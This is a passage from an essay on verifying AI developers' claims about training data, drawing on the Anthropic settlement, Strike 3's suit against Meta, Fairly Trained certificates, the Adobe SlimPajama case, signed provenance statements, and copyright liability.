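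It is unclear how far the authors' side could test the statement. Anthropic had given their lawyers a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training data but took it back in April 2025, and said it could not count all the copies it had made. The judge held such gaps against Anthropic. The authors' experts had still learned a good deal about the training data, so their lawyers might well have objected to an obvious falsehood. They had little reason to look for a subtle one, because the settlement releases claims over past training on the listed books whether or not the statement is true. An author who later found the statement to be false would probably have to argue that Anthropic had obtained the settlement by fraud.

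Anthropic must also destroy the downloaded files and certify in writing that it has done so, unless the law requires it to keep them. Destroying the files may keep those copies out of future models, but it doesn't change existing weights. The certificate is another claim of absence, namely that no copy remains on any of the company's machines.

A court approved the settlement in July 2026, and the Authors Guild repeated Anthropic's statement in its summary of the decision. Several appeals followed, mostly over lawyers' fees, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), and 100 authors and publishers who had left the settlement filed their own suits. If those suits go ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask for the records needed to test Anthropic's statement.

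### What Meta stated about downloaded films

Strike 3 Holdings and a related company, which produce adult films, sued Meta in July 2025. They allege that Meta downloaded their films through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to train video models. They traced 157 downloads to 47 internet addresses belonging to Meta. They count 6,008 downloads of at least 2,396 films between 2018 and 2025 when they include other addresses that they believe Meta secretly used.

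In its motion to dismiss the case, Meta (2025) wrote that the film companies "cite no facts to suggest" that it had ever used adult pictures or films to train AI. This is an argument that the other side lacks evidence, which Meta could make without searching any dataset, though news readers could easily take it for a denial. Meta's lawyers signed the motion, and no witness swore to it.

Meta did offer reasons to doubt the allegation. The 157 downloads come to about 22 a year, which it said looks like employees or visitors watching films, not a company collecting data. They began in 2018, four years before Meta started researching video generation, according to the complaint. Meta also noted that its terms of service forbid users to generate such content, but a rule about what users may generate is weak evidence of what a model was trained on.

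In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case (Lee 2026, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*). She held that the film companies did not have to show that Meta had trained on their films, because they were suing over the downloading and sharing of those films. She found it plausible that someone had coordinated the downloads to gather data, because addresses in different groups had on the same day fetched files with similar names, from pornography to cartoons, as a program searching for a keyword might. But at this stage a judge has to assume that the facts alleged are true.

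According to the law firm Marks Gray, the two sides agreed in July that Strike 3 could amend its complaint, after which Meta could answer or try again to have the case dismissed. No court has decided whether Meta trained a model on these films, and the film companies could win the case without anyone settling that question.

### Certificates and borrowed datasets

Some developers try to avoid these disputes by training only on material they have permission to use. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex founded in 2024, certifies such models. The developer describes its data sources in writing. Each source must be licensed for the purpose, under a suitable open licence, in the public domain or owned by the developer. The developer must also explain how it checks its suppliers' rights and what training records it keeps. Fairly Trained reviews the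 answers and can withdraw a certificate if they turn out to be wrong.

This procedure can catch a developer that has misunderstood its licences or never asked where a collection came from. It does not replay the training or search the data for the novel. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a developer has a sensible policy, but weaker evidence that all its data complied with that policy. If a developer licenses 20 collections and each has an independent 5% chance of containing some pirated text, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

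A lawsuit against Adobe shows how this could happen. In December 2025 Elizabeth Lyon, an author of guides for writers, filed a proposed class action over SlimLM, a family of small language models that Adobe designed to help people with documents on their phones. Adobe had said that it trained SlimLM on SlimPajama, a public dataset released by the chip company Cerebras. Lyon alleges that SlimPajama was made from an earlier public dataset, RedPajama, which contained Books3, and that SlimLM was therefore trained on her books.

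If she is right, an Adobe engineer could have honestly sworn that they never downloaded Books3. SlimPajama's name did not suggest that it contained Books3. Cerebras had also cleaned the text and removed duplicates, so comparing file hashes with those of Books3 would not have revealed the books. An ordinary search for sentences from the books would have found them, and Adobe could have run one before training because SlimPajama was public.

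### What a signature adds

A developer can sign a statement listing the datasets, code and settings used to make a model, and attach it to the model file. Tan and colleagues propose writing such statements in a standard format called in-toto and signing them with Sigstore, a free service widely used for software. The statement contains the hash of the model file. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm who signed the statement, which file it describes, and that neither the statement nor the file has changed since.

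A signed statement can be false, or it can leave out what a customer needs to know. A developer that secretly added a novel to its training data could sign a list that omits it. If a developer signed the sentence "We trained this model on SlimPajama" and added the dataset's hash, every check would succeed, but a customer who wanted to avoid Books3 still wouldn't know whether the model was trained on it. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed histories will always be available or reliable.

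A signature is more useful later, when somebody finds a problem. If Lyon's account of SlimPajama is correct, a signed statement naming that dataset would be close to proof that the model was exposed to Books3, and the developer could not easily disown the statement. Signatures make developers easier to hold responsible, which helps only if a false claim has serious consequences.

### Whether liability makes testimony good enough

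When a large company swears that it never deliberately trained on LibGen, a court has good reason to take the statement seriously. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. The *Bartz* settlement covers 482,460 works, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion, which helps to explain why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion. A company that lies about using a whole pirate library also has to trust everyone who knows about it to keep quiet. Internal documents and testimony have already exposed the use of such libraries at Anthropic and OpenAI, and any engineer who leaves on bad terms could expose it elsewhere.

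The threat is much smaller for a single novel. If a lie has a 1% chance of being discovered, the expected penalty is at most $1,500, which would hardly deter a large developer. An author who never registered her copyright may not be able to claim these damages at all. The *Bartz* settlement excluded unregistered books, which is one reason fewer than half a million works were eligible, out of over seven million downloaded copies. Whistleblowers are also less likely to help, since perhaps nobody at the company knows that the book was in the data.

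The main weakness of testimony is that a developer may not know everything in its training data. Fear of punishment discourages lying, but it can't give a witness knowledge that the company doesn't have. Suppose a novelist thinks there is a 2% chance that the developer would lie to her and a 20% chance that it has her book without knowing. A penalty that eliminated every lie would still leave the 20% chance. Honest developers can easily have text they don't know about, as the Olmo team did with the ZebraLogic questions.

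Liability could give developers a reason to search their data, but US copyright law can also discourage them from doing so. As Stein notes, a court can reduce damages to $200 per infringement if the infringer acted in good faith. A developer that finds the novel in its data and trains on it anyway loses that defence, while one that never searched might still try to use it. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but an author would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. Requiring developers to search before training, and penalising those that don't, would remove the advantage of not knowing.

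Until such a duty exists, the novelist's lawyer can get more useful testimony by asking a witness how the company searched for her book than by asking whether the company used it. An engineer who swears that the company "did not use" the book may be repeating what a colleague said. But if the engineer swears to having searched a named set of files on a certain date, with a certain program, and found no match, that testimony is firsthand and an expert can repeat the search.
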